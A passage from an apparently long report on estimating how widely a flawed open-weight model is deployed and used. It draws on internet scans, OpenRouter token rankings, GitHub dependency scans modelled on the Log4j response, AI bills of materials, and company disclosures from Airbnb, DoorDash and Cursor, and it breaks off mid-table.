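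The formula requires the same servers to be present in both scans. These scans were five months apart, and 36% of the hosts in the joint scan appeared only once. Suppose 25,000 servers are exposed on any day, but only 40% of those from September are still exposed at the same address in February. Of the 10,600 servers in the first scan, 4,240 would remain. The second scan found 12,269 servers, or 49% of the 25,000, so it should find about 2,080 of those 4,240. The formula then gives 10,600 × 12,269 / 2,080 ≈ 62,500, two and a half times the assumed 25,000. A server that changes address has the same effect as one that is no longer exposed, because it looks like one server disappeared and a new one appeared.

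Every server should also have the same chance of being found, at least in one of the scans. But a company server that is always on will probably be in both lists, and a home computer that is on for an hour a day in neither. Suppose each scan has a 90% chance of finding each of 10,000 permanent servers and a 5% chance of finding each of 40,000 occasional ones. Each scan finds 9,000 + 2,000 = 11,000 servers. The overlap is 8,100 + 100 = 8,200, and the estimate is 11,000 × 11,000 / 8,200 ≈ 14,800, although the true number is 50,000.

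The two scans must also count the same kind of server. Censys removed likely honeypots, and it isn't clear that LeakIX did. If 4,000 of LeakIX's servers were honeypots that Censys had excluded, they could never appear in the overlap. Removing them from LeakIX's count would lower the estimate for m = 5,000 from 26,000 to about 17,500.

These errors bias the estimate in different directions and may not cancel. Two independent scanners could avoid much of this error by scanning on the same day, checking the same ports and applying the same test for decoys. They could also match servers by their list of installed files as well as by address, and make separate estimates for cloud servers and home connections. For an advisory, they should count only the servers that hold the flawed file. The estimate would then show roughly how complete the list of operators to contact is. It would still exclude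 laptops running Ollama with its default settings, because neither scan can reach them and they therefore don't affect n₁, n₂ or m.

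## OpenRouter: counting tokens served

Many people use an open model through a hosting company, also called a host or inference provider, without having the model's files. Neither download counts nor internet scans can detect these users. Several hosts may offer the same open model at different prices and speeds. A router is a service that receives a request naming a model from a customer's program and forwards it to a host that serves that model.

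OpenRouter is a large service of this kind, offering over 300 models from more than 60 hosts in 2025. OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* (2025), a page about one of these models, explains that the service picks hosts that can handle the prompt's length and settings, and falls back on others to keep the model available. Every request passes through OpenRouter, so the company can measure how much each model is used on the service.

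### What OpenRouter logs and publishes

For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the host, the number of tokens and some technical details, such as whether the model called a tool. It publishes part of this data as a ranking. According to *AI Model Rankings*, each model's figure includes the tokens in both prompts and answers but excludes requests that customers keep private. *OpenRouter's Daily token totals for top 50 models* describes a more detailed public dataset, with daily figures for 50 models and one combined figure for all others.

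The rankings list each version of a model separately, unlike Ollama's pull counts. In the week to September 9, 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 handled 12.3 trillion tokens and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423, apparently an older version, handled 4.84 trillion. If DeepSeek had fixed a flaw in 0423 before releasing 0731, the flawed version would still have handled 28% of the two versions' combined tokens. Free and paid versions also have separate entries, so an author who needs a model's total has to add them.

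### The 100-trillion-token study

OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z analyzed these logs together in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which covers billions of requests with a total of over 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers had no access to the text of prompts or answers, so to find out what people used the models for, they relied on a Google classifier. OpenRouter runs it on about 0.25% of prompts and answers, using at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that OpenRouter classifies text only from customers who agree to this in exchange for a discount. Companies with confidential data are probably less likely to agree, so the sample may underrepresent them.

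Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. Their average over the whole year was 26.7%, split almost evenly between Chinese models and those from other countries. Roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52% of open-model traffic, and programming came second.

The mix of tasks differed a lot between developers. Roleplay and casual conversation often accounted for more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming accounted for 40% to 60% of Qwen's. This matters for an advisory because the harm from a flaw depends on the task. A tendency to write insecure code would affect a larger share of Qwen's traffic, while a tendency to encourage a distressed person's delusions would probably affect a larger share of DeepSeek's.

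Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from a single platform and leave out enterprise usage, models on people's own machines and closed internal systems. Those gaps are hard to reconcile with their description of OpenRouter as a "representative lens" on large-scale use. English made up 83% of the tokens, and a single large account caused most of a spike in tool use in May 2025. The platform was also small compared with the biggest closed services. In *State of AI*, the post that announced the study, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) put OpenRouter at just over 1 trillion tokens a day, compared with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API.

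### The 2026 rankings

The study's figures are already out of date. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, calculated that open-weight models had reached 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models. Total traffic has grown even faster. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the platform handled 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of late November 2025. The business reporter 刘 (2026) writes in *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* that it handled 235 trillion in the week to December 6, 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 accounted for 85.9 trillion of these, more than the next nine models combined.

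Positions change within weeks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the entry without the "1017", had 41 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11 (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). In the week ending November 22, it had 15.4 trillion, while the 1017 version had 65 trillion. An advisory that cites a traffic figure should therefore give the week and the exact version.

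The ranking can also include models of unknown origin. In September 2026, an anonymous developer released "Space Bunny Alpha" on OpenRouter, which reached third place in less than a week, with almost 14 trillion tokens. In *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung*, 陈 (2026) reports speculation that the model came from the Chinese company MiniMax, which neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed. If an anonymous model like this were derived from a flawed base model, its customers could not tell from its name.

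### Two models that downloads and traffic rank differently

Lambert and Brand compared OpenRouter's traffic with their download counts in *The ATOM Report*. OpenRouter gave them a list of the ten open models that served the most tokens each month. In two cases, the traffic and the downloads lead to very different conclusions.

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, in December 2025. By January 2026 it had 27.2% of open-model tokens in this data, but Lambert and Brand found no corresponding rise in Hugging Face downloads. One would expect this from a hosted model of this size, because few people have the hardware to run it and a host can serve millions of requests from a single copy. If Xiaomi served the model itself, it didn't need to download it.

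The price probably explains much of the surge. OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* (2025), a page for the free version, lists a price of $0 and a planned end date of January 26, 2026. OpenRouter's *MiMo-V2-Flash* (2025) shows the paid version at 79.7 billion tokens a week in May 2026. OpenRouter's weekly total was about 7 trillion tokens in late 2025. If the total was similar in January and open models still had a third of it, 27.2% of their share would have been roughly 630 billion tokens, about eight times the May figure. This rough comparison suggests that a flaw discovered in January would have affected far more traffic than the same flaw discovered in May. Download counts would not have shown this rise and fall in traffic.

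By contrast, the Llama models' share of open-model tokens fell from a peak of 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Cumulative downloads of Meta's models kept growing after that, from 323.7 million to 476 million in the six months to March 2026, or about 25 million a month, which is some evidence that people still used them. Some of these downloads were surely automated, but Llama also accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, which are harder to attribute to test pipelines.

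The zero is misleading because the data include only each month's top ten models. Suppose the top ten handled 2 trillion tokens in a month, and the tenth handled 60 billion. Five Llama models with 50 billion tokens each would together have handled 250 billion, an eighth of the top ten's total, but Meta's share would still appear as zero. The fuller data support this reading. Aubakirova and colleagues rank Meta third among open-model developers for the year to November 2025, with 3.96 trillion tokens. They also list a Llama coding model among the Western open models whose programming traffic had surged by the last quarter of 2025, after Meta's share had supposedly reached zero.

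Much of Llama's remaining use probably never passes through a router. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which runs on a good laptop, accounts for about a third of the family's downloads. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that the OpenRouter study has this problem with small models in general, because many of them run on ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, outside managed services. The study's finding that small models are losing share may therefore reflect only which models people pay others to host.

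### Do downloads and traffic agree?

Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter for their own study and rejected it. They describe its selection of models and its user base as limited, and its figures as skewed toward models that have no API elsewhere. The skew arises because, when a developer sells access to its own model, large customers can buy from the developer directly and never appear in OpenRouter's data. Longpre and colleagues consider their filtered download counts by far the most reliable measure of adoption.

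Lambert and Brand treat traffic as a complementary signal of which models people use. They report that downloads agree with other usage data, which is convincing at the country level. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months, and they also took the lead in downloads and derivatives.

The agreement does not hold for individual developers. The table lists the study's token totals for November 2024 to November 2025 alongside Lambert and Brand's cumulative downloads as of the nearest date they report.

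| Developer | Tokens on OpenRouter | Downloads | Date of download count | Tokens per download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 trillion | 128.2 million | January 2026 | 112,000 |
| Qwen | 5.59 trillion | 325.4 million | September 2025 | 17,000 |
| Meta (Llama) | 3.96 trillion | 323.7 million | September 2025 | 12,000 |
| Mistral | 2.92 trillion | 124.3 million | January 2026 | 23,000 |

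The tokens per download in the last column aren't meaningful on their own, because the people who download a model are mostly not the people who send requests to a host. But they show that no single rate converts downloads into tokens. DeepSeek has about nine times as many tokens per download as Llama, and the gap would be much wider between a model like MiMo-V2-Flash and a small Llama. Downloads and traffic show similar trends by country partly because Qwen leads in downloads, DeepSeek leads in traffic, and both are Chinese. An advisory can't rely on this averaging across models, because it concerns one model and its derivatives.

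Longpre and colleagues are right that OpenRouter is a poor basis for ranking models by adoption. It is still useful for a warning, where the aim is to avoid missing deployments, because it can reveal ones that download counts would not, such as MiMo-V2-Flash. High traffic is good evidence that people are using a model, but low traffic or a rank outside the top ten is very weak evidence that they aren't. The warning's author should therefore use OpenRouter only to add models and hosts to the list of those affected.

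### From tokens to users

A token count measures work, and people differ enormously in how much work they give a model. Let T be the tokens a model handles in a day, n the average number of requests per user, and k the average number of tokens per request. The number of users is then

U = T / (n × k).

A coding agent is a program that carries out a programming task by calling a model repeatedly, often sending large amounts of code each time. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests routinely contained more than 20,000 tokens of input. If one programmer's agent makes 600 requests a day with 25,000 tokens each, it uses 600 × 25,000 = 15 million tokens a day. Someone who asks a chatbot five short questions a day, at 1,500 tokens per request, uses 7,500 tokens. The programmer uses as many tokens as 2,000 of these chat users.

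Suppose a flawed model handles 150 billion tokens a day and all its users belong to one of these two groups.

| Share of tokens from coding agents | Programmers | Chat users | Total users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 200,000 | 209,900 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 1,000,000 | 1,009,500 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,005,000 |
| 0% | 0 | 20,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

The same traffic can come from 10,000 people using agents or 20 million using chat. Moving 5% of the tokens from agents to chat raises the number of users a hundredfold, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the amount of chat traffic, even when agents use nearly all the tokens. An author who knows only that a model is "mostly for coding" can't estimate its users to within a factor of ten.

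The study's categories help a little in estimating users from token counts. DeepSeek's traffic in 2025 was mostly conversation and Qwen's included a lot of programming, so DeepSeek probably had more users per token. But roleplay conversations can also use many tokens per user, because the app may resend a long story in full with every new message.

Requests are a better unit than tokens, but they still count the programmer in the example as 120 chat users, down from 2,000. OpenRouter publishes each developer's share of text requests, and in the week to December 6, 2026 this gave a very different ranking from tokens. 刘 reports that the Chinese models in the top ten had 6.4 times as many tokens as the American ones, but the four leading American developers had 46.9% of requests and the four leading Chinese developers had 43.9%. These figures don't cover exactly the same models, but the difference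 is too large for that to be the main reason.

Growth figures have the same problem. The platform's 235 trillion tokens came from 8.16 billion requests, an average of about 28,800 tokens each, up from about 5,400 in late 2025. Tokens grew about 33-fold in a year, while requests grew only about sevenfold, from roughly 1.1 billion a week. Longer requests explain most of the remaining growth, and neither figure shows how many new people there were.

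Counting accounts would avoid these distortions but undercount users. OpenRouter had over 5 million developers in December 2025, and one developer may run an app with 100,000 users on a single account. Estimating the number of end users requires figures from the finished products.

### Hosts as points of contact

Even without any conversion, traffic has two advantages over downloads. It shows current use, because a model with tokens in last week's ranking answered requests last week, even if some were tests. The figures, which OpenRouter updates daily, can also show within days whether traffic to a flawed version falls after an advisory.

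OpenRouter's page for each model also lists the hosts that serve it, so anyone issuing an advisory can contact them directly. A host that replaces the flawed weights or withdraws the model protects all its customers at once, including those who never read the advisory. Hosts can also forward the advisory to their customers.

The author should contact every host before any of them withdraws the model. OpenRouter's fallbacks are meant to keep a model available, so if one host stops serving it, the router may send the same requests to another host with the same flawed weights. OpenRouter itself could prevent this by removing the model or redirecting requests to a corrected version.

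OpenRouter could also provide better numbers than it publishes. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked what share of a model's users returned in later months, so the company can count separate users for each model. An author should ask for that count, the share of requests that comes from the largest accounts, and the names of any anonymous or renamed entries that use the flawed weights. The data should cover several months, because a notice sent only to last week's users would miss people who stop using a model and later return. In the study, several groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then partly recovered, including people who had first used DeepSeek R1 in April 2025 and returned about three months later.

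Apps that use OpenRouter are another lead, but its public leaderboards include only those whose developers add optional identifying information to their requests, according to the sample code on OpenRouter's page for MiMo-V2-Flash.

Each host knows what share of a model's use arrives through OpenRouter, so it can also help to estimate the traffic that OpenRouter never handles. If a host served 10 billion tokens of the flawed model through OpenRouter last week, and this was 5% of its total for that model, it served 10 billion / 0.05 = 200 billion tokens in total. Adding up these totals across hosts gives a far better estimate of hosted use than the ranking does. The sum still leaves out any host that doesn't work with OpenRouter, so the author has to find those separately, starting with the large cloud companies and the developer's own API.

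## Dependency scans, from Log4j to model names in code

Some software that uses open models is public, so anyone can search its code to see which models it loads. Such a search identifies individual projects, while download and token counts give only totals. Security teams have long searched ordinary software in a similar way, by following its dependencies.

A dependency is software that another piece of software needs in order to work. If a clinic's booking program uses a package that prints reports, that package is a direct dependency of the program. If the report package uses another package to write log files, the log package is an indirect dependency of the booking program, whose developers may never have heard of it. Projects usually list their direct dependencies in a file, such as pom.xml for Java or requirements.txt for Python. To find everything that a faulty package affects, a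 scan looks up every package that lists it, then every package that lists one of those, and so on until it finds no more.

### The Log4j count

On December 9, 2021, a bug became public in Log4j, a Java package that writes log files. The bug let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Google (2021) used its Open Source Insights project to check every version of every package on Maven Central, the most important public collection of Java packages. By December 16 it had found 35,863 affected packages, more than 8% of the collection. The average security advisory for Maven Central affects 2% of packages, and the median affects less than 0.1%.

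Only about 7,000 of the affected packages depended on Log4j directly. For over 80%, the bug was more than one level down in the dependency chain, most often five levels and sometimes as many as nine. Most developers who checked only their own list of dependencies would have missed it.

Google soon halved its total to just over 17,000 packages as of December 19, or about 4% of Maven Central. The original notice about the bug had named both log4j-api, the interface that other programs call, and log4j-core, which does the logging. After a correction clarified that only log4j-core had the bug, Google counted only packages that depend on log4j-core. The drop came from this narrower definition and not from repairs, because Google counted a package as affected if any of its versions was, including old ones. Google didn't update the figures for direct and indirect dependencies, so they still describe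 the larger group.

A search for a flawed model can go wrong in the same way. Code often loads both the weights and the tokenizer from a model's repository. The tokenizer splits text into tokens. A project that loads only the tokenizer isn't affected by a flaw in the weights, but a search for the model's name will still find the project.

### How a scan finds models

Models are harder to trace than Java packages because projects rarely list them in one place. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 popular projects by hand. In 58.9% of them, the models' names appeared only in the source code, and just 21.2% named all their models somewhere else, usually in the README. A scan for models therefore has to read the source code.

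Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2024), in *PeaTMOSS*, did this for public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, as of July 2023. Their method had four steps:

1. They listed 474 "signatures", each a combination of a library and a command that loads a model with it. The best known is from_pretrained(), a command in Hugging Face's Transformers library.
2. They searched for these signatures in public repositories with at least five stars (GitHub's version of likes), leaving out forks and archived projects. A fork is a copy of a project under another account.
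3. They analyzed the structure of the code to remove false matches, such as commands that a developer had disabled by turning them into comments. This left 28,575 repositories.
4. They read the model's name from inside the command, as in from_pretrained("bert-base-multilingual-cased").

The scan matched a loading command to a model in the dataset for 15,129 repositories, which together used 2,530 different models. In the other 47%, it found a loading command but could not match it to a model.

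Two later teams adapted the method. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, repeated the search in February 2025 to look for license conflicts. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, used GitHub's own search in the summer of 2025 and kept only active, somewhat popular Python projects.

| Study | Date of search | Repositories with loading commands | Matched to a model | Different models |
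|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | July 2023 | 28,575 | 15,129 | 2,530 |
| Wang and colleagues | February 2025 | 28,065 | 12,180 | 3,988 |
| Banyongrakkul and colleagues | June–July 2025 | 239,586 before filtering, 10,260 after | 4,067 | 3,018 |

The table can't show whether use of open models grew, because the three searches had different rules. The 239,586 repositories in the last row are raw text matches, and the filters removed 96% of them before anyone analyzed the code.

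All three teams started with loading commands and traced them to models. Someone writing an advisory has to start with one model and find the projects that use it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, did this for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, for example because their files could run an attacker's code. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, in any type of file, and found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 repositories. This search also finds names in configuration files, which a search for loading commands would miss.

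Nguyen and colleagues then checked which of these repositories also publish finished packages. They found 185 packages, mostly container images, from 111 repositories. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, whose plugin for Hugging Face names a flagged model that classifies the sentiment of text. Everyone who runs the published image may depend on that model indirectly. But the researchers linked images to models through the source code, and an image might leave out the relevant code or download the weights only when it starts. Comparing hashes of the files in an image with those of the flawed weights would show whether the image contains them.

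A project also depends on the flawed model indirectly if it uses a derivative of that model's weights. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, a 2025 study of 3,859 applications, traced 98,436 models back to 161 base models, an average of about 610 for each. Searching only for the base model's name would miss projects that name only a derivative, so an author should first list the derivatives and then search for all their names. Several hundred names are manageable, since Nguyen and colleagues searched for almost 17,000. The list will still omit derivatives whose uploaders did not name the parent model.

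### Matches that aren't deployments

The model that appeared most often in Nguyen and colleagues' search was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing. It appeared 976 times in 350 repositories, mainly in automated tests. When the researchers kept only non-test Python files, 817 of the 5,040 repositories remained. This filter may also have removed repositories with real uses in other programming languages.

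Banyongrakkul and colleagues checked 383 of their matching files by hand and found that 19% were false matches. Some had the loading command in a comment or in example code. Others contained a similar command from an unrelated library, or belonged to a third-party package copied into the project. Improved software removed about half of these errors.

A scan can correctly find a model's name in code that was never deployed, or in a deployed program that runs a different model. Among 650 popular projects that load models, Yasmin and colleagues classified 11% as educational, such as tutorials, and another 27% as tools that help developers use models. A tutorial may have no deployments even if thousands of people read it. In 149 of the 401 applications they studied in detail, the code offered several interchangeable models. A program that lets its operator choose among five models will match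 a search for any of them, but each deployment may use only one.

Forks and abandoned projects also inflate the count. If a project has 2,000 forks, an unfiltered search could find the same line of code 2,001 times. Researchers usually exclude forks and set minimum levels of popularity and activity, which can remove most of the data. Koohjani and Costa (2025), in *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models*, planned a study of the roughly 15,000 projects that Jiang and colleagues had matched to models. Only 790 of those projects had more than 200 stars, at least 10 contributors and recent code changes.

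Filters based on popularity and activity suit research on well-maintained software, but they are risky for a safety warning. A hospital may publish the code of its triage system and get no stars for it. A program that nobody has changed since 2023 may still run every day, and its users are unlikely to get a fix unless somebody contacts the operator. It is better to use popularity and activity to decide which projects to check first, and to discard only those that clearly don't use the model.

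### What a scan misses

The largest omission is private code, because public searches don't cover companies' internal repositories. Nobody knows what share of deployments this leaves out, but the missing share probably includes most commercial products. Nguyen and colleagues consider their figures a likely lower bound.

Public code may also not contain the model's name. Koohjani and Costa distinguish between names that developers write into the code and names that the program looks up when it runs. The program may look in a configuration file, which a scan can read if the file is public, or in an environment variable, which is set on the operator's own machine and never appears in the repository. The name is easier to find when a developer stores it in a variable a few lines above the loading command. Banyongrakkul and colleagues' software could follow such variables, which helped it cover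 64% more of the relevant files than the older method.

The choice of library can also mislead. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (Zine, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Python library also works with other providers and with models that developers host themselves. A program that appears to use OpenAI may therefore send its requests to a Qwen model on the company's own server.

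The same model can also have different names in code. The hospital group from the earlier example, which copied its weights to local storage, might load them from a folder called "/models/chat". Ollama users write "llama3.1" where Hugging Face users write "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct". Even on Hugging Face, one model can appear as "roberta-base" or "FacebookAI/roberta-base". A search has to include all of these names, and the people writing it can't anticipate the ones that operators made up.

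Wang and colleagues checked each model name they found against Hugging Face and discarded names no longer listed there. This removes typing errors, but it would also remove every project that still names a model its publisher has taken down, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A search for a flawed model should therefore skip this check.

It is possible to correct for some of these errors. Let H be the number of public projects in which a search finds the model's name, p the share of them that really use the model, and q the share of all public projects using the model that the search finds. The number of public projects that use the model is then

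N = H × p / q.

Suppose a search finds 600 projects, and a hand check of 100 random ones shows that half really use the model (p = 0.5). If the search finds 45% of all public users (q = 0.45), N = 600 × 0.5 / 0.45 ≈ 670. If it finds only 25%, N = 1,200. The hand check gives a good estimate of p, but no similar check can sample the projects the search missed. Jiang's and Wang's teams could match 53% and 43% of repositories to a model, and these shares are a rough starting point for q. They may be too high for a model that people mostly run through Ollama or from local folders.

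Even a perfect N would count projects rather than deployments or users. One repository may contain the code for a program installed on 100,000 computers, while another may contain an experiment that was run at most once. A scan is therefore more useful for finding large deployments to investigate than for calculating a total.

### Runner packages and Scarf's index

A scan may also show that a project depends on a runner, such as Ollama or vLLM, without showing which model the project runs. Download data for these packages don't show the model either, even when the data are unusually clean.

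Scarf, the company that recorded the container pulls for LinuxServer.io, tracks nearly 700,000 open-source packages. In August 2026 it launched a public index of AI adoption, which its founder describes in *Ollama Ahead of Azure?* (Press, 2026). The index ranks AI companies and platforms by how many different organizations download related packages on a given day. An organization counts once per provider per day, whether it downloads once or 10,000 times, so automated systems distort the index much less than they distort other download counts.

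When the index launched, Ollama ranked sixth among platforms for running models, ahead of Microsoft's Azure. Press says that a download of an Ollama package shows only that an organization uses Ollama, and that Scarf does not try to infer which model it runs. The index could help estimate how many organizations a bug in Ollama affects, but not how many a flaw in a model such as Qwen or Llama affects.

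Kimi, the model family behind Cursor's Composer 2, ranked relatively low. The ranking is weak evidence about how many people use Kimi models, because a company can run one through a general-purpose runner or a host without installing any package that Scarf associates with Kimi.

### Bills of materials for models

A bill of materials could fill some of these gaps. It lists the components in a piece of software, where they came from, and what they depend on. The idea comes from manufacturing, and according to *TAIBOM* (2025), a US government agency formalized it for software in 2018. A company that keeps one for each of its products can check an advisory against its private code without showing that code to anyone.

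The Log4j crisis showed the need for dependency scans. After the fix came out, more than 40% of Log4j downloads were reportedly still of vulnerable versions. Brian Fox of Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies didn't know what was in their applications and were "still trying to build their inventory before they start to react".

Two standard formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX and includes machine learning models among the components a bill can list. People often call a bill with such entries an ML-BOM. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives an example entry for a text-to-speech model, with fields for the model's task, architecture, training data, inputs and outputs. A "pedigree" field names the older model that the developers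 started from, gives its version number and links to its own bill.

The pedigree field matters most for tracing a flaw. If Cursor had given its customers a bill of materials for Composer 2 that listed Kimi K2.5 in this field, they could have seen that an advisory about Kimi K2.5 applied to them.

SPDX has a separate AI profile, a set of fields for describing models. Some software supports both SPDX and CycloneDX. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a record of a model's origin, license, architecture, training and risks that customers can export in either format.

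There is little evidence on how many organizations produce these bills. The large collections come from researchers who generated the bills themselves. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic generator on all 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had the fields the format requires, but AI-specific information, such as limitations and safety risks, was often missing. The generator takes its information from the model's page, so it can't list a parent model that the uploader never named.

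These bills also describe models, but someone writing an advisory needs to know which applications contain those models. The best available evidence on applications comes from Yasmin and colleagues, who found that about a fifth of projects name all their models outside the code. Most of these projects name them in a README file, which gives much less information than a bill of materials, so complete bills are probably rare among open-source applications.

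### Contacting the maintainers

The main advantage of a dependency scan over a counter is that it identifies projects whose maintainers an author can contact directly. Those maintainers can then warn their own users. Internet scans also find specific deployments, but often only as an address whose owner is unknown.

Many maintainers won't answer. Wang and colleagues reported 60 license conflicts to active and widely used projects. By the time the paper came out, developers had confirmed 11 conflicts, fixed 8 of those, and rejected 9 others. They had not replied about the remaining 40. A safety flaw might get more attention than a license problem, but whoever writes the advisory should plan for follow-up messages and publish without waiting for every reply.

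Where the author reports the problem may also matter. In Wang and colleagues' sample of license discussions, developers closed 61% of those on GitHub within a day, and 12% were still open at the end of the study, compared with half of those on Hugging Face model pages. If an affected project's maintainers use both sites, GitHub is probably the better place to contact them.

During the Log4j crisis, Google published a list of 500 affected packages that many others depended on, so that volunteers could start where a fix would help most. Responders to a flawed model could likewise start with projects that publish packages or container images, and with tools that load the model by default. A change by the maintainers of one such project or tool can reach many deployments whose operators never see the advisory.

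How the model's developer releases the fix also affects how much work maintainers have to do. Only 12% of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied specified a version of their model. Most of the others should pick up the corrected weights automatically if the developer publishes them at the same address. If the corrected model has a new name, every maintainer has to edit the code. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that projects added, removed or replaced models in only 14% of their releases, about a third as often as they changed ordinary libraries. At that rate, many projects would probably keep the flawed model for a long time.

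Fixing a project to one version is still good security practice, and Hugging Face recommends it, because it stops an attacker who takes over a model's page from replacing the weights unnoticed. The advisory should give the exact identifier of the corrected version so that projects fixed to an earlier one can switch too.

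## From deployments to users: products built on open models

One deployment may serve a single person or millions, so a few large products can account for most of a model's users. The first step in estimating users should therefore be to identify those products.

The best-documented examples come from a joint investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) began in April 2026. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and the committees' chairmen published a report on November 20. The report's first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but "much of that use is hard to track".

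| Company | Open model | Feature | How the public learned of it | Direct users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen | Support assistant; summaries of support cases and calls | Chief executive Brian Chesky, October 2025 | Guests and hosts |
| DoorDash | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | Internal code reviewer | Co-founder Andy Fang, July 2026 | DoorDash's engineers |
| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2, a coding model in Cursor | An outside developer, March 2026; executives then confirmed it | Programmers who use Composer 2 |

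### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Airbnb gave the committees figures for two features. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an assistant for guests and hosts handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another model summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Over 30 days, that is about 2.4 million exchanges and 7.5 million summaries.

Neither figure is a count of people. If an exchange is a whole conversation and nobody returns within the month, the assistant has 2.4 million monthly users. If an exchange is a single message and the average user sends six a month, it has 400,000. The summaries are harder to convert into users, because a dispute between a guest and a host can put two people's data into one summary, while a guest who calls four times about a broken lock may produce four.

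The summaries probably still involve more people than the assistant does, although customers are less likely to know about them. Someone who phones Airbnb and never opens the assistant is also a user, because the model summarizes what they said. If a flaw made the model leave safety complaints out of its summaries, the caller would have no way of noticing. An author who looked only for chatbots built on Qwen would miss the summaries.

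Knowing that Airbnb uses Qwen isn't enough to link the company to a particular flaw. Both IANS and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post about the report, identify the models only as customized versions of Qwen. Qwen has over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US government commission on China. A flaw may affect some Qwen releases but not others, and Airbnb's customization may have removed it, so only Airbnb could determine whether its models have the flaw.

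DoorDash's customer numbers can't be used to estimate how many people use its internal code reviewer, because customers don't send it requests. According to the committees' letter to DoorDash (2026), Fang's post said that the reviewer sends harder tasks to a closed American model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. Yarger and Rogal (2026), in *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*, report that it reviews more than 10,000 proposed code changes in a typical week. If each engineer submits five a week, the reviewer has about 2,000 users. The number for Kimi K2.6 may be different, because the article appeared two months before Fang's post, and a later DoorDash article on testing the reviewer still describes the production version as running only on Claude models.

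News coverage can blur the difference between a company's customers and a model's users. Fortune (2026) presents DoorDash as an example of consumer-facing companies turning to Chinese models, and describes a new tool for ordering food through an AI agent just before Fang's praise for Moonshot's model, Kimi. Fang's July 6 post was about code review, but a reader of the article could easily conclude that Kimi handles customers' orders. A flaw in the model could still harm customers, for example if it missed a bug in the payment software during code review. An advisory should describe that risk separately and not count DoorDash's customers as users of the model.

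DoorDash also uses many other open models. Bot Mutiny reports that the company told the committees about 25 Chinese model families in "non-trivial" use, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold could leave out features with many users. At the $1.20 per million tokens that Luong gives for Kimi K2.5, $5,000 buys about 4.2 billion tokens, enough for 2.8 million short requests of 1,500 tokens each, though DoorDash's own costs may be higher or lower.

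Cursor's total number of customers would overstate the reach of Kimi K2.5, because Cursor also offers other companies' models. The relevant figure is the number of people who use Composer 2, and it may change quickly. DoorDash's tests already included Composer 2.5, so anyone estimating the reach would need to know how many customers still use Composer 2 and whether Composer 2.5 started from the same weights.

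### From product users to affected users

When a company publishes only its total number of users, an author can estimate how many of them a flawed model affects:

affected users = product users × share who use the AI feature × share of requests sent to the model.

Take a hypothetical shopping app with 100 million monthly users. Suppose 5% of them use its AI assistant, which sends 40% of its requests to the flawed model and the rest to a closed one. The estimate is

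100 million × 5% × 40% = 2 million affected users.

An advisory that used only the first figure would overstate the number fiftyfold.

The second factor depends on how the feature works. A share of 5% may be realistic for an assistant that people have to open. A feature that runs automatically, like Airbnb's summaries, can involve everyone who contacts support, including people who would never choose to use AI. All the figures have to cover the same period. Multiplying an app's registered accounts by the share of monthly users who open the assistant would count people who stopped using the app years ago.

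The third factor is a share of requests, which equals the share of users only if the app always sends each user to the same model. If the app chooses a model at random for every request, a user who sends n requests has a probability of 1 − 0.6ⁿ of reaching the flawed model at least once. The table applies this formula to the assistant's 5 million users.

| Requests per user in a month | Chance of reaching the flawed model | Affected users |
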